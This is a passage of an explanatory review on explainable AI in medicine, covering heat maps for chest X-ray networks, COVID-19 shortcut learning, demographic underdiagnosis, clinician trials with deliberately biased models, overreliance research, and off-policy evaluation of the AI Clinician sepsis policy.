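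The paper advises caution about this measure because the maps that scored badly looked more focused and understandable. Given the randomization tests, a map's appearance is weak evidence in its favour. A better reason for caution is that a network may respond unpredictably to an image unlike any in its training data. Grad-CAM keeps a single patch of the X-ray, while randomly scattered pixels preserve a rough impression of the whole chest.

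### COVID-19 networks that read the markers

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Most had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so a network could do well just by recognising the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of versions. They drew on two collections of X-rays:

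| | Without COVID-19 | With COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Data set I | 112,120 from one American hospital | 408 from journal figures and websites |
| Data set II | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

Networks trained on data set I did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on data set II. DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, so they seem to mean half of the margin above 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. On that reading, a network with an AUC of 0.99 would drop to about 0.75. Networks trained on data set II also did much worse on data set I, although the images in data set II came from a single region.

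Simpler models lost as much performance as the large network, so the network's complexity didn't explain the gap. The gap also remained when the team counted an outside X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so it didn't come from infected patients whose lungs looked normal.

They then made heat maps with an extension of Integrated Gradients. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many highlighted arrows added for publication or laterality markers, the letters that show the left or right side of the body. Others highlighted the corners of the image or the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely examine for COVID-19.

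DeGrave and colleagues treated the maps as clues and tested them by editing X-rays. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, and compared the effect with 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. The marker swap raised the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's log-odds by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures are for single examples, so they show that markers and positioning could change a diagnosis but not how often they did.

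The team also trained a second kind of network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and the reverse. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also often added or removed markers. The classifiers usually classified the altered images as the opposite class. These image pairs, a form of counterfactual explanation, can reveal differences that a heat map would not show. For example, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that positive and negative images in COVIDx, a popular public data set, differed in sharpness and contrast, while those in three data sets compiled by medical professionals did not. A network that relied on sharpness could produce a heat map centred on the lungs, because the lungs would be sharper too.

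Testing a network at another hospital is a good way to expose shortcuts, but it misses those that also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays entered from the front or the back, at unfamiliar hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could score well in both by detecting sex. The researchers conclude that hospitals should not deploy such models without explainable AI. Their best evidence, though, came from editing the images, and they used the heat maps mainly to decide what to edit.

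### Recorded race

Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks identified Black patients on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 at the hospitals that supplied the training data, and 0.96 to 0.98 elsewhere.

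The team then looked for the cause. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The networks did not depend on bone brightness either, since their performance barely changed when the researchers removed it.

Heat maps did not help. No region stood out consistently, and when the researchers covered the highlighted areas, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. In most cases, the networks performed nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They also did well on images filtered to leave only the finest detail, which the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays. A method that ranks locations is not useful if the information is spread across the whole image.

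Other kinds of scan may be different. In heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race less accurately and did not generalize well to other institutions. They seemed to rely on other characteristics that vary with race in large groups of patients.

Detecting race doesn't by itself harm anyone. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that diagnostic networks use this ability in ways that produce worse results for some groups, but they didn't test this. Their study shows that a developer can't stop an X-ray network from detecting race by deleting a region or blurring the image a little.

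### Whose disease the networks miss

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked directly for unequal results. They trained networks on three American data sets, separately and together, with 707,626 X-rays in all. One output was "no finding", meaning the network detected no disease. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a disease who get this label. If a hospital used the network to decide whom doctors see first, the underdiagnosed patients would wait longest.

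In the data set from a Boston hospital, the only one that recorded race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women, for instance, had a higher rate than white women. The networks also raised fewer false alarms for these groups, so they tended to call these patients healthy rather than making more mistakes of every kind.

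The pattern did not hold in the data set from the National Institutes of Health, a research hospital that selects its patients. There, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, though the rate for the over-80s was based on very few X-rays.

The arithmetic behind the COMPAS dispute also applies here. Suppose a network misses 30% of sick patients in a young group and 15% in an old group, and the disease is much more common among the old. All the figures in this table are invented.

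| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sick | 300 | 800 |
| Sick but labelled "no finding" | 90 | 120 |
| Healthy and labelled "no finding" | 560 | 120 |
| Share of "no finding" labels that are wrong | 14% | 50% |

A sick young patient is twice as likely to be missed as a sick older one, yet a "no finding" result is far more reliable for young patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same pattern for women and younger people. They prioritize the underdiagnosis rate, the share of sick patients who are missed, because a missed patient may get no treatment.

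A separate cutoff for each group could equalize underdiagnosis, but it would require knowing every patient's group and could cause more false alarms in some groups. The labels are also a problem because a program extracted them from radiologists' reports, so they may contain both the doctors' missed diagnoses and the program's errors. If doctors overlook disease more often in some groups, the true gaps could differ from the measured ones.

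Newer and larger models have not removed the gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examined models trained on images and text. On the Boston X-rays, the underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points.

Heat maps revealed none of these gaps. It isn't clear what a heat map for "no finding" should highlight, because that output depends on disease being absent everywhere in the image.

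### Whether a heat map can justify a diagnosis

Suppose a network labels an X-ray as pneumonia and the heat map covers the lower right lung. That area contains a cloudy patch, but also ribs, blood vessels and perhaps a tube inserted during treatment. The map doesn't show which of these the network used, or whether it responded to their shape, brightness or texture. A network that detects the tube could produce the same map as one that detects the infection.

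A radiologist looks for findings, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart. A heat map contains no findings, so the viewer has to supply them. A radiologist who sees a cloudy patch under the hot area will naturally assume that the network detected it too. Adebayo and colleagues call this risk confirmation bias. The risk is greatest when the diagnosis looks plausible, which is also when a doctor has least reason to check it.

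In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods can't assure a doctor or patient that an individual decision is correct. Like Rudin, they point out that the explanation can be wrong too, so a doctor who uses it to check the network has two uncertain outputs instead of one. They recommend thorough testing on many patients, including some at other hospitals, as a more direct way to establish that a system is safe. They still see a use for explanations in development and auditing, where researchers can look for patterns over many cases.

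*To explain or not to explain?* reports similar arguments, including evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) also finds that post-hoc methods have limited faithfulness and have had too little clinical testing.

*Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* accepts that current methods are unsatisfactory but argues that doctors should still be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output. A doctor has to discuss the choice of treatment with the patient and may be legally liable for it. Neither of them can tell from a model's average accuracy whether it is wrong about this patient. These are strong reasons to want better explanations, but they don't make heat maps more reliable.

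The COVID-19 audit is a harder problem for anyone who would rely on testing alone, because a shortcut can work at the second hospital and fail at the third. But the audit supports giving explanations to auditors, a use that Ghassemi and colleagues accept. It gives little support for showing a heat map to a doctor who has one patient and no time to edit the image and rerun the network.

A heat map is probably more useful for raising doubts about a diagnosis than for confirming it. If the hottest area is a letter in the corner of the X-ray, the doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. Even when the map highlights the lung, the network may have used a tube, the sharpness of the image or the patient's sex.

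Designers can make the map more trustworthy by building it into the model, as Rudin suggests. *MedicalPatchNet* divides an X-ray into patches, scores each one separately and averages the scores. A map of these scores shows exactly what the model averages, so no second algorithm is needed to produce the map. The doctor would know how much each patch contributed to the diagnosis, but would still have to guess what the network detected in it.

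## A trial of explanations when the diagnostic model is biased

A heat map that highlights the patient's bones instead of the lungs could help a doctor spot a bad model, but only if the doctor notices this and acts on it. Regulatory guidance had called for explanations to limit the harm from model errors, but nobody had established whether this works. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) tested it in a randomized trial.

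The 457 participants worked in 13 American states as nurse practitioners, physician assistants or doctors who specialise in hospital inpatients. In an online survey, they read vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. Each vignette gave the symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely each of three diseases was to have caused the failure: pneumonia, heart failure, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways.

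The trial used nine vignettes. The first two came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy. In the next six, an AI model gave each disease a score from 0 to 100; three used a standard model and three a biased one. In the last vignette, participants got advice from an imaginary colleague instead of the AI. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone.

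The trial's registry entry, copied in BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three faults that the researchers built into the biased models. Each model had one of them:

| Disease with the faulty score | When the model always gave it a high score |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | The patient's body-mass index was 30 or more |
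| COPD | The researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray |

The scores for the other two diseases came from the standard model. The first two faults are unfair biases because they cause false alarms for older or heavier patients. The third resembles the COVID-19 shortcuts because the score depends on how the image was processed.

The explanations were Grad-CAM heat maps, which appeared over the X-ray whenever a disease scored above 50. The researchers meant the maps to reveal the faults. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps for the biased models focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives low bone density in patients over 80 as an example.

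### Diagnostic accuracy

Without AI, participants got 73.0% of their assessments right (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table compares the other conditions with that baseline.

| Condition | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, scores only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 | 75.9% |
| Standard model, with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 | 77.4% |
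| Biased model, scores only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 | 61.7% |
| Biased model, with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 | 63.9% |

The biased models reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy much more than the standard model improved it. According to The Hospitalist, most of the drop came from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom the clinicians correctly judged not to have it. Specificity would be expected to fall if clinicians believed a model that always predicted disease for certain patients.

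If the heat maps had let clinicians catch the biased model, accuracy should have returned to near 73%. It was only 2.3 points higher with the maps than without them, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have recovered a good part of the lost accuracy or made it slightly worse. Even with the maps, clinicians were clearly less accurate than with no AI.

The survey differed from hospital work in ways that could have affected the result. Participants couldn't examine the patients or order another test, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. They were fairly young, with a median age of 34. They saw only three vignettes with a biased model, whereas a doctor who used the same model for months might notice that it gives every patient over 80 a high pneumonia score. Radiologists might have read the maps better. The trial tested only one kind of explanation and had no group that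 received special training in how to use it.

On the other hand, the researchers had made the faults unusually easy to spot. A real model's bias would probably be weaker, and its heat maps would often cover some of the lung. If clinicians miss an obvious fault, a hospital shouldn't expect them to find a subtle one. Jabbour recommends looking for biased behaviour before a model goes into use. Comparing the model's false alarms for patients over and under 80 would be enough to find the pneumonia fault.

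### Measuring overreliance

Accuracy doesn't directly show how people use advice. Overreliance means accepting a model's wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting its correct advice. To tell overreliance from calibrated trust, researchers have to look separately at cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no diagnosis in 100 cases and is right in 80. Two doctors each accept its answer in 80 cases and choose the opposite answer in the other 20.

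| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts when the model is right (80 cases) | 78 | 64 |
| Accepts when the model is wrong (20 cases) | 2 | 16 |
| Total accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Correct final diagnoses | 78 + 18 = 96 | 64 + 4 = 68 |
| Overreliance | 2 of 20, or 10% | 16 of 20, or 80% |
| Underreliance | 2 of 80, or 2.5% | 16 of 80, or 20% |

Doctor A catches nearly all of the model's errors, while Doctor B accepts 80% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. A study that only counted how often each doctor agreed with the model would find no difference between them. B would do better by accepting every answer, which would give 80 correct diagnoses.

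Now suppose an explanation makes B more willing to accept every answer, so that B accepts 90% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. B's score rises from 68 to 72 + 2 = 74, although overreliance has also risen, from 80% to 90%. In general, if a person accepts a share a of the answers regardless of whether they are right, and the model is right with probability p, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

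Accepting more advice raises this number whenever p is above one half. If the model were right in only 40 of the 100 cases, the same explanation would lower B's score from 44 to 42. An experiment that uses only a good model could therefore make more overreliance look like better judgement.

Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by including biased models. If the heat maps had simply made clinicians accept more advice, accuracy should have risen with the standard model and fallen further with the biased ones. If the maps had helped clinicians detect errors, the biased models should have reduced accuracy much less. Neither pattern is clear in the results, because accuracy was slightly higher with the maps for both the standard and the biased models.

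Agreement with a wrong answer is also not always caused by the model. B might have made six of the 16 accepted errors without any advice. Researchers can separate such errors from those the model caused by asking for a diagnosis before and after showing the model's answer. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* did this with clinicians who identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Clinicians often corrected their first answer when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, it either had no significant effect or misled them.

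The same study measured how the clinicians' confidence changed. After a correct prediction, confidence rose by an average of 0.296 with the AI alone and 0.409 with explanations added. After a wrong prediction, it fell by 0.056 with the AI alone and 0.154 with explanations. Both differences suggest better calibration, but the standard errors were large, so the results justify a bigger study and are not yet evidence that explanations helped.

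### The effort of checking an explanation

Many earlier experiments had found that people make more accurate decisions when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of these experiments the AI would have done even better on its own. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people identified 51% correctly alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone got 87% right. In a case like this, people can improve just by accepting more of the AI's advice, as Doctor B did.

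Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing only how confident the AI was. The explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

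For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer. A participant who saw praise highlighted in the first sentence could easily stop reading before a negative ending. In a pilot study with 50 beer reviews, highlighting the evidence for both answers made people less likely to accept wrong advice than highlighting the evidence for only one, though it didn't make them more accurate overall.

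Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which explanations can improve whatever they contain. To test ways of making people think, the researchers showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour.

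One group worked without the AI. Two others saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also saw a warning when the AI was uncertain. Each of the remaining three groups had an obstacle that was meant to prompt careful thought:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to choose an answer first and could then revise it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

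Taken together, the three obstacles significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The obstacles also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't, so in a hospital they might do least for the staff who need them most. Every group with AI advice also saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations contributed to the improvement or whether having to think before accepting the advice was enough.

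Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI if they are easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they stand to gain. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How much they overrelied on it depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were and how much money they could earn.

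Suppose the AI is wrong about one maze in five, and a participant earns 10 cents for each error she catches. Checking every answer then earns her an average of 2 cents per maze. If she values the effort of solving a maze herself at 6 cents, she does better to accept the AI's answer. But if the AI draws its route, she can check whether it crosses a wall. If she values that effort at only 1 cent, checking is worthwhile. If catching an error earned 40 cents, the average gain would be 8 cents per maze, so even solving the maze herself would be worthwhile. These figures are invented, but they show why an explanation can help on a hard maze and be useless on an easy one, where checking it takes no less effort than solving the maze.

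This account fits the other two experiments. To check the highlighted words in a beer review, a participant has to read the rest of the review, which is the whole task. In the meal experiment, the obstacles left explanations as hard to check as before but reduced the time and effort people could save by accepting them immediately.

It may also explain what happened in the X-ray trial. A clinician can quickly see that a heat map highlights bone, but this shows only that the score is unreliable. She must then diagnose the patient without the model's help, which is the work she hoped to avoid. Unlike a line through a maze, a heat map can't prove whether the answer is right. But Jabbour and colleagues did not vary the effort involved, so other explanations are possible. Clinicians may not have understood the maps, or may have assumed that the network had detected something in the bones that they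 couldn't see.

### When higher trust is a bad sign

Explanations can also increase people's trust in a model without helping them use it better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians diagnosed skin lesions without AI, with AI, and with an AI that explained its answers. Among 109 clinicians, the AI raised balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions, from 66.2% to 72.3%, though 31 of them did worse with the AI than without it. Adding explanations increased trust and confidence but produced no further significant gain in accuracy (p = 0.34). If diagnoses are no more accurate, it is hard to see how extra confidence helps a patient, and it might discourage a doctor from asking for a second opinion.

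A good explanation of a bad model should lower trust in it. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) surveyed 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Nearly all saw explanations of a model that recommended loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME and less common tools. In one example, a man and a woman had the same age, education, occupation and working hours, but the model recommended a loan for only one.

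The better participants understood this model, the less they trusted it (correlation −0.28). The researchers' analysis suggests that perceived bias explains this link. People who understood the model better saw more bias in it, and those who saw more bias trusted it less. Once the analysis accounted for perceived bias, understanding had no significant effect on trust.

Three further experiments each changed one thing and compared two groups. The figures below are differences between the groups, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

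| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show exact values in a chart of the biased model | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Show the biased model in a more complicated chart | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

Trust rose in both the second and third experiments, but the increase was justified only in the second. In the third, the model was as unfair as before, and people noticed less of the unfairness. A company that measured only trust would count both changes as improvements, and the complicated chart would cost less to make.

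Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study had an easier task than the clinicians in the X-ray trial, because their model had only five inputs and one of them was labelled "sex". The clinicians had a heat map, which can't label a region "age", so they had to work out why the model was using bones. Some of Kaufman's participants may have suspected bias from the label alone, and a few considered even the fairer model discriminatory. The study also measured trust with a questionnaire, so it doesn't show that anyone would have rejected the model's unfair recommendations.

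People also trusted the loan model more when they thought it would approve them, or when they agreed that it should turn them down. Trust can therefore reflect both how well people understand a decision and whether they like it.

Language models that can read images can now write explanations of the charts and heat maps that SHAP, LIME and saliency methods produce. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven images of this kind, each once without text and once with an explanation by one such model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and of their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Only 75 participants passed all the attention checks, but their results were similar.

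Perceived understanding rose most for a heat map of a circuit board, by 0.53 points, and it rose more among people who seldom used explanation tools than among those who used them often. Nearly all of the increase in trust was statistically associated with this increase in perceived understanding. But Truss and colleagues didn't test whether people had understood the images, or whether they could tell a wrong prediction from a right one. They acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could have created an illusion of understanding. In Kaufman's surveys, people's ratings of their own understanding correlated only weakly (0.33) with their test results.

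Some of the extra trust may have come from information that had little to do with how the model reached its answer. The researchers had instructed the language model to include any relevant accuracy improvements from the original studies, so participants read in the text about the circuit board that heat maps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This improvement is a reason to think well of the tool in general, but only weak evidence that the model is right about this particular board.

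## Reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment

Every vignette in the X-ray trial had a correct diagnosis, so the researchers could tell when a model had misled a clinician. Treatment is harder to judge, because nobody knows how the same patient would have done on a different dose. This is a serious problem in sepsis, in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids to keep up blood pressure. If fluids are not enough, the patient is in septic shock and also needs vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure mainly by narrowing the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of hospital patients with septic shock die, and experts still debate the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

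In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The AI Clinician could not learn by experimenting on patients, the way an agent learns by trial and error in a game, so it learned from records of how doctors had treated past patients.

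### A policy computed from patient records

The records came from 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston hospital. Komorowski and colleagues used 80% of these for training. They divided each record into four-hour blocks, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. Each block had 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and the treatment given.

A clustering algorithm then sorted the blocks into 750 groups. It places 750 centres among the data, assigns each block to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its blocks, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each group is one state, and the program treats all patients in a state as interchangeable.

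An action is a combination of two doses for the next four hours. Each drug has five dose levels, one for no drug and four that each cover a quarter of the non-zero doses doctors had given, which makes 25 possible actions. The program counted how often each action in each state led to each other state. For example, if doctors chose an action 200 times in some state, and 140 of those times the patient was in a particular better state four hours later, the program estimated the probability of that transition as 0.7. It ignored any transition that occurred fewer than five times, so it could not recommend treatments that doctors had hardly ever tried.

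The reward was 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with nothing in between. Rewards one block later counted for 1% less. The Q-value of action a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

where T is the probability of moving to state s′, R the reward on arriving there and V the value of being there. Suppose a patient's next state will be either a better one, worth 80, or a worse one, worth −20. These figures are invented.

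| Action | Chance of better state | Chance of worse state | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor | 70% | 30% | 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 |
| Low dose | 85% | 15% | 0.99 × 65 = 64.4 |

The policy chooses the low dose in this state. That changes the value of every state that can lead to it, so the program recalculates all the values and picks the best action in each state again, repeating both steps until no choice changes.

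The AI Clinician contains no deep network. Its policy is a table with 750 rows, short enough to print, and anyone can get the code from Imperial College London's *AI Clinician* page, which makes it much more open than COMPAS. But each row gives only a state, which is a list of average measurements, and a dose, which was chosen only because it had the highest Q-value.

The policy also depends on chance, because the clustering that defines its states starts from random positions. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues trained a similar policy with 100 states, then repeated the clustering four times from other random positions. On average, the new policies recommended the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. A doctor could therefore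 get different advice about the same patient from the same data and method.

### Estimating the value of an untried policy

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Komorowski and colleagues tested it on another 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States. Doctors there had given vasopressors 17% of the time, and the AI Clinician would have done so 30% of the time. The median estimate of its policy's value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions.

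Without the 1% discount, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of (100 − 84.5) / 200, or about 8%. With the discount, the implied rate is even lower. In hospital, 16.4% of these patients died, so the estimate implies that adjusting the doses of two familiar kinds of drug would at least halve deaths. Such a large benefit needs strong evidence, because Komorowski and colleagues write that all attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed over the previous 10 to 15 years.

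The estimate comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses records of decisions made under one policy to work out how well another would do. Simply comparing patients on high and low doses would be misleading, because doctors give the most drugs to the sickest patients. Importance sampling looks instead for patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends, and gives each patient a weight:

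w = product over all decisions of π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

estimated value = (1 / N) × Σ w × R

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s under a policy. The old policy is the one the doctors followed, R is the patient's total reward and N is the number of patients.

Suppose the new policy always recommends a single action in each state, and doctors chose that action half the time. Each match multiplies a patient's weight by 1 / 0.5 = 2, and a single mismatch reduces it to zero. After ten decisions, the chance of matching every time is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Out of 3,855 patients, about 4 would match throughout, each with a weight of 1,024. The estimate depends on those patients' outcomes. Without the discount, the estimate is calculated as follows.

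| Survivors among the four | Importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 106 | 100 |
| 3 | 53 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

One more death lowers the first estimate by 53 points, almost twice the reported gap between the AI Clinician and the doctors. If all four survive, the estimate is above 100, which no policy can achieve.

Matching works somewhat better in real records than in this example because some patients have short stays and few decisions to match. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's creators, tested their own sepsis policy on 3,855 patients. The effective sample size, which they define as the number of patients with a weight above zero, averaged 25. Those patients stayed an average of 3.7 blocks, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 blocks for patients in general. The estimate therefore provides little information about people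 who need days of treatment. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action would have matched only 167 patients.

A larger test set gives only limited help. In the example above, 79,073 patients would give about 77 complete matches after ten decisions, but probably none after 18, the number of blocks in a full 72-hour record. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) again put the effective sample for the 3,855 patients at "only a few dozen". They conclude that learning from records is more reliable for refining what doctors already do than for discovering new treatments, because a policy close to current practice matches the treatment of more patients.

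Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by evaluating a slightly softened policy, which follows the recommendation 99% of the time and picks another action 1% of the time. This uses every patient's record but adds little information. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, then in the example a patient whose treatment departs from the policy once in ten decisions gets about 1/2,400 of the weight of a patient whose treatment always follows it.

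### Lower variance at the price of statistical bias

Basic importance sampling is statistically unbiased if the states record everything that influenced both treatment and survival, but its variance can be very large. Other estimators reduce the variance but introduce some bias.

The AI Clinician study used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate between −100 and 100, as the table above shows, but it also introduces bias. If a data set had only one patient, dividing by that patient's weight would cancel it, and the estimate would be the patient's outcome. Averaged over many such data sets, the estimate would equal the value of the doctors' policy, whatever policy the researchers meant to evaluate. The bias shrinks as the number of patients grows, but it depends on how many of them carry a substantial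 weight.

A model-based estimate uses the table of transition probabilities to predict what would happen under the new policy, so it doesn't need matching patients. The estimate varies little between samples, but any error in the table carries over into it. Policy training makes this worse by choosing the actions that look best in the table, including those that look good by chance.

Doubly robust estimators combine both approaches. For a single decision, the formula is:

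average of [model's prediction for the new policy + w × (actual outcome − model's prediction for the action taken)]

Suppose every patient survives, so the true value is 100, but the model predicts 60 for either of two actions. Half of the patients match the new policy and have a weight of 2. Importance sampling gives 200 for each patient who matches and 0 for each of the others. The doubly robust formula gives 60 + 2 × 40 = 140 for each patient who matches and 60 for each of the others. Both methods average 100, but the doubly robust values are much less spread out. With a long series of decisions, the weights can still become huge, so researchers often use a weighted version here too, which brings back some bias.

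The typical error of an estimate is the square root of the sum of its squared bias and its variance. The following invented figures show why a stable estimate can be misleading.

| Estimator | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 10 | 40 | 41 |
| Model-based | 40 | 3 | 40 |

The last two are about equally wrong, but only the weighted estimate shows its uncertainty.

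When Gottesman and colleagues repeated their sepsis analysis on 50 random splits of the data, the unweighted estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of values, while the model-based ones were stable at around 70. But with that study's stronger discount, even a policy that saved every patient would be worth only about 50, unless patients also left intensive care much sooner. A weighted doubly robust estimate ranked the learned policy above the doctors' policy, but that method retains some of the model's upward bias. With a weighted estimate that used no model, the advantage disappeared, and the best-scoring policy was never to give either drug.

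### Why never treating can look best

Only patients who received neither drug match a policy of never treating. They were less ill to begin with, so most survived. The records contain hardly any very sick patients who went untreated, so no weighting can show how very sick patients would fare without treatment.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed the same absurd result in the original paper, where never treating scored higher than the doctors' decisions in most of the 500 versions of the AI Clinician. Jeter and colleagues suspected that the evaluation also scored the AI policy too highly. Some patients die despite good treatment, and these deaths count against the doctors. If the AI policy recommends something different from what the doctors did for such patients, their records get almost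 no weight, so the deaths hardly count against it.

They then built their own version using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. For one patient, their agent recommended no treatment even though blood pressure stayed below the usual target of 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period. They also argue that four-hour blocks are too long for vasopressors, which work almost at once. Within one block, a patient's pressure could collapse and then recover after a dose. The average would look normal, so the agent could learn that patients with normal pressure need vasopressors.

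The AI Clinician's creators answered Jeter and colleagues in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agree that the estimate for never treating reflects only the healthiest patients, but deny that the AI policy benefits in the same way, since it gives more vasopressor than doctors do. They object that Jeter and colleagues used a different model and a narrower group of patients, so the example of one patient is not evidence about the AI Clinician. They accept that four-hour time steps are coarse. They defend rewarding survival alone because treatments that improve blood pressure in the short term can make patients more likely to die later. They describe the system as a proof of concept that is "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

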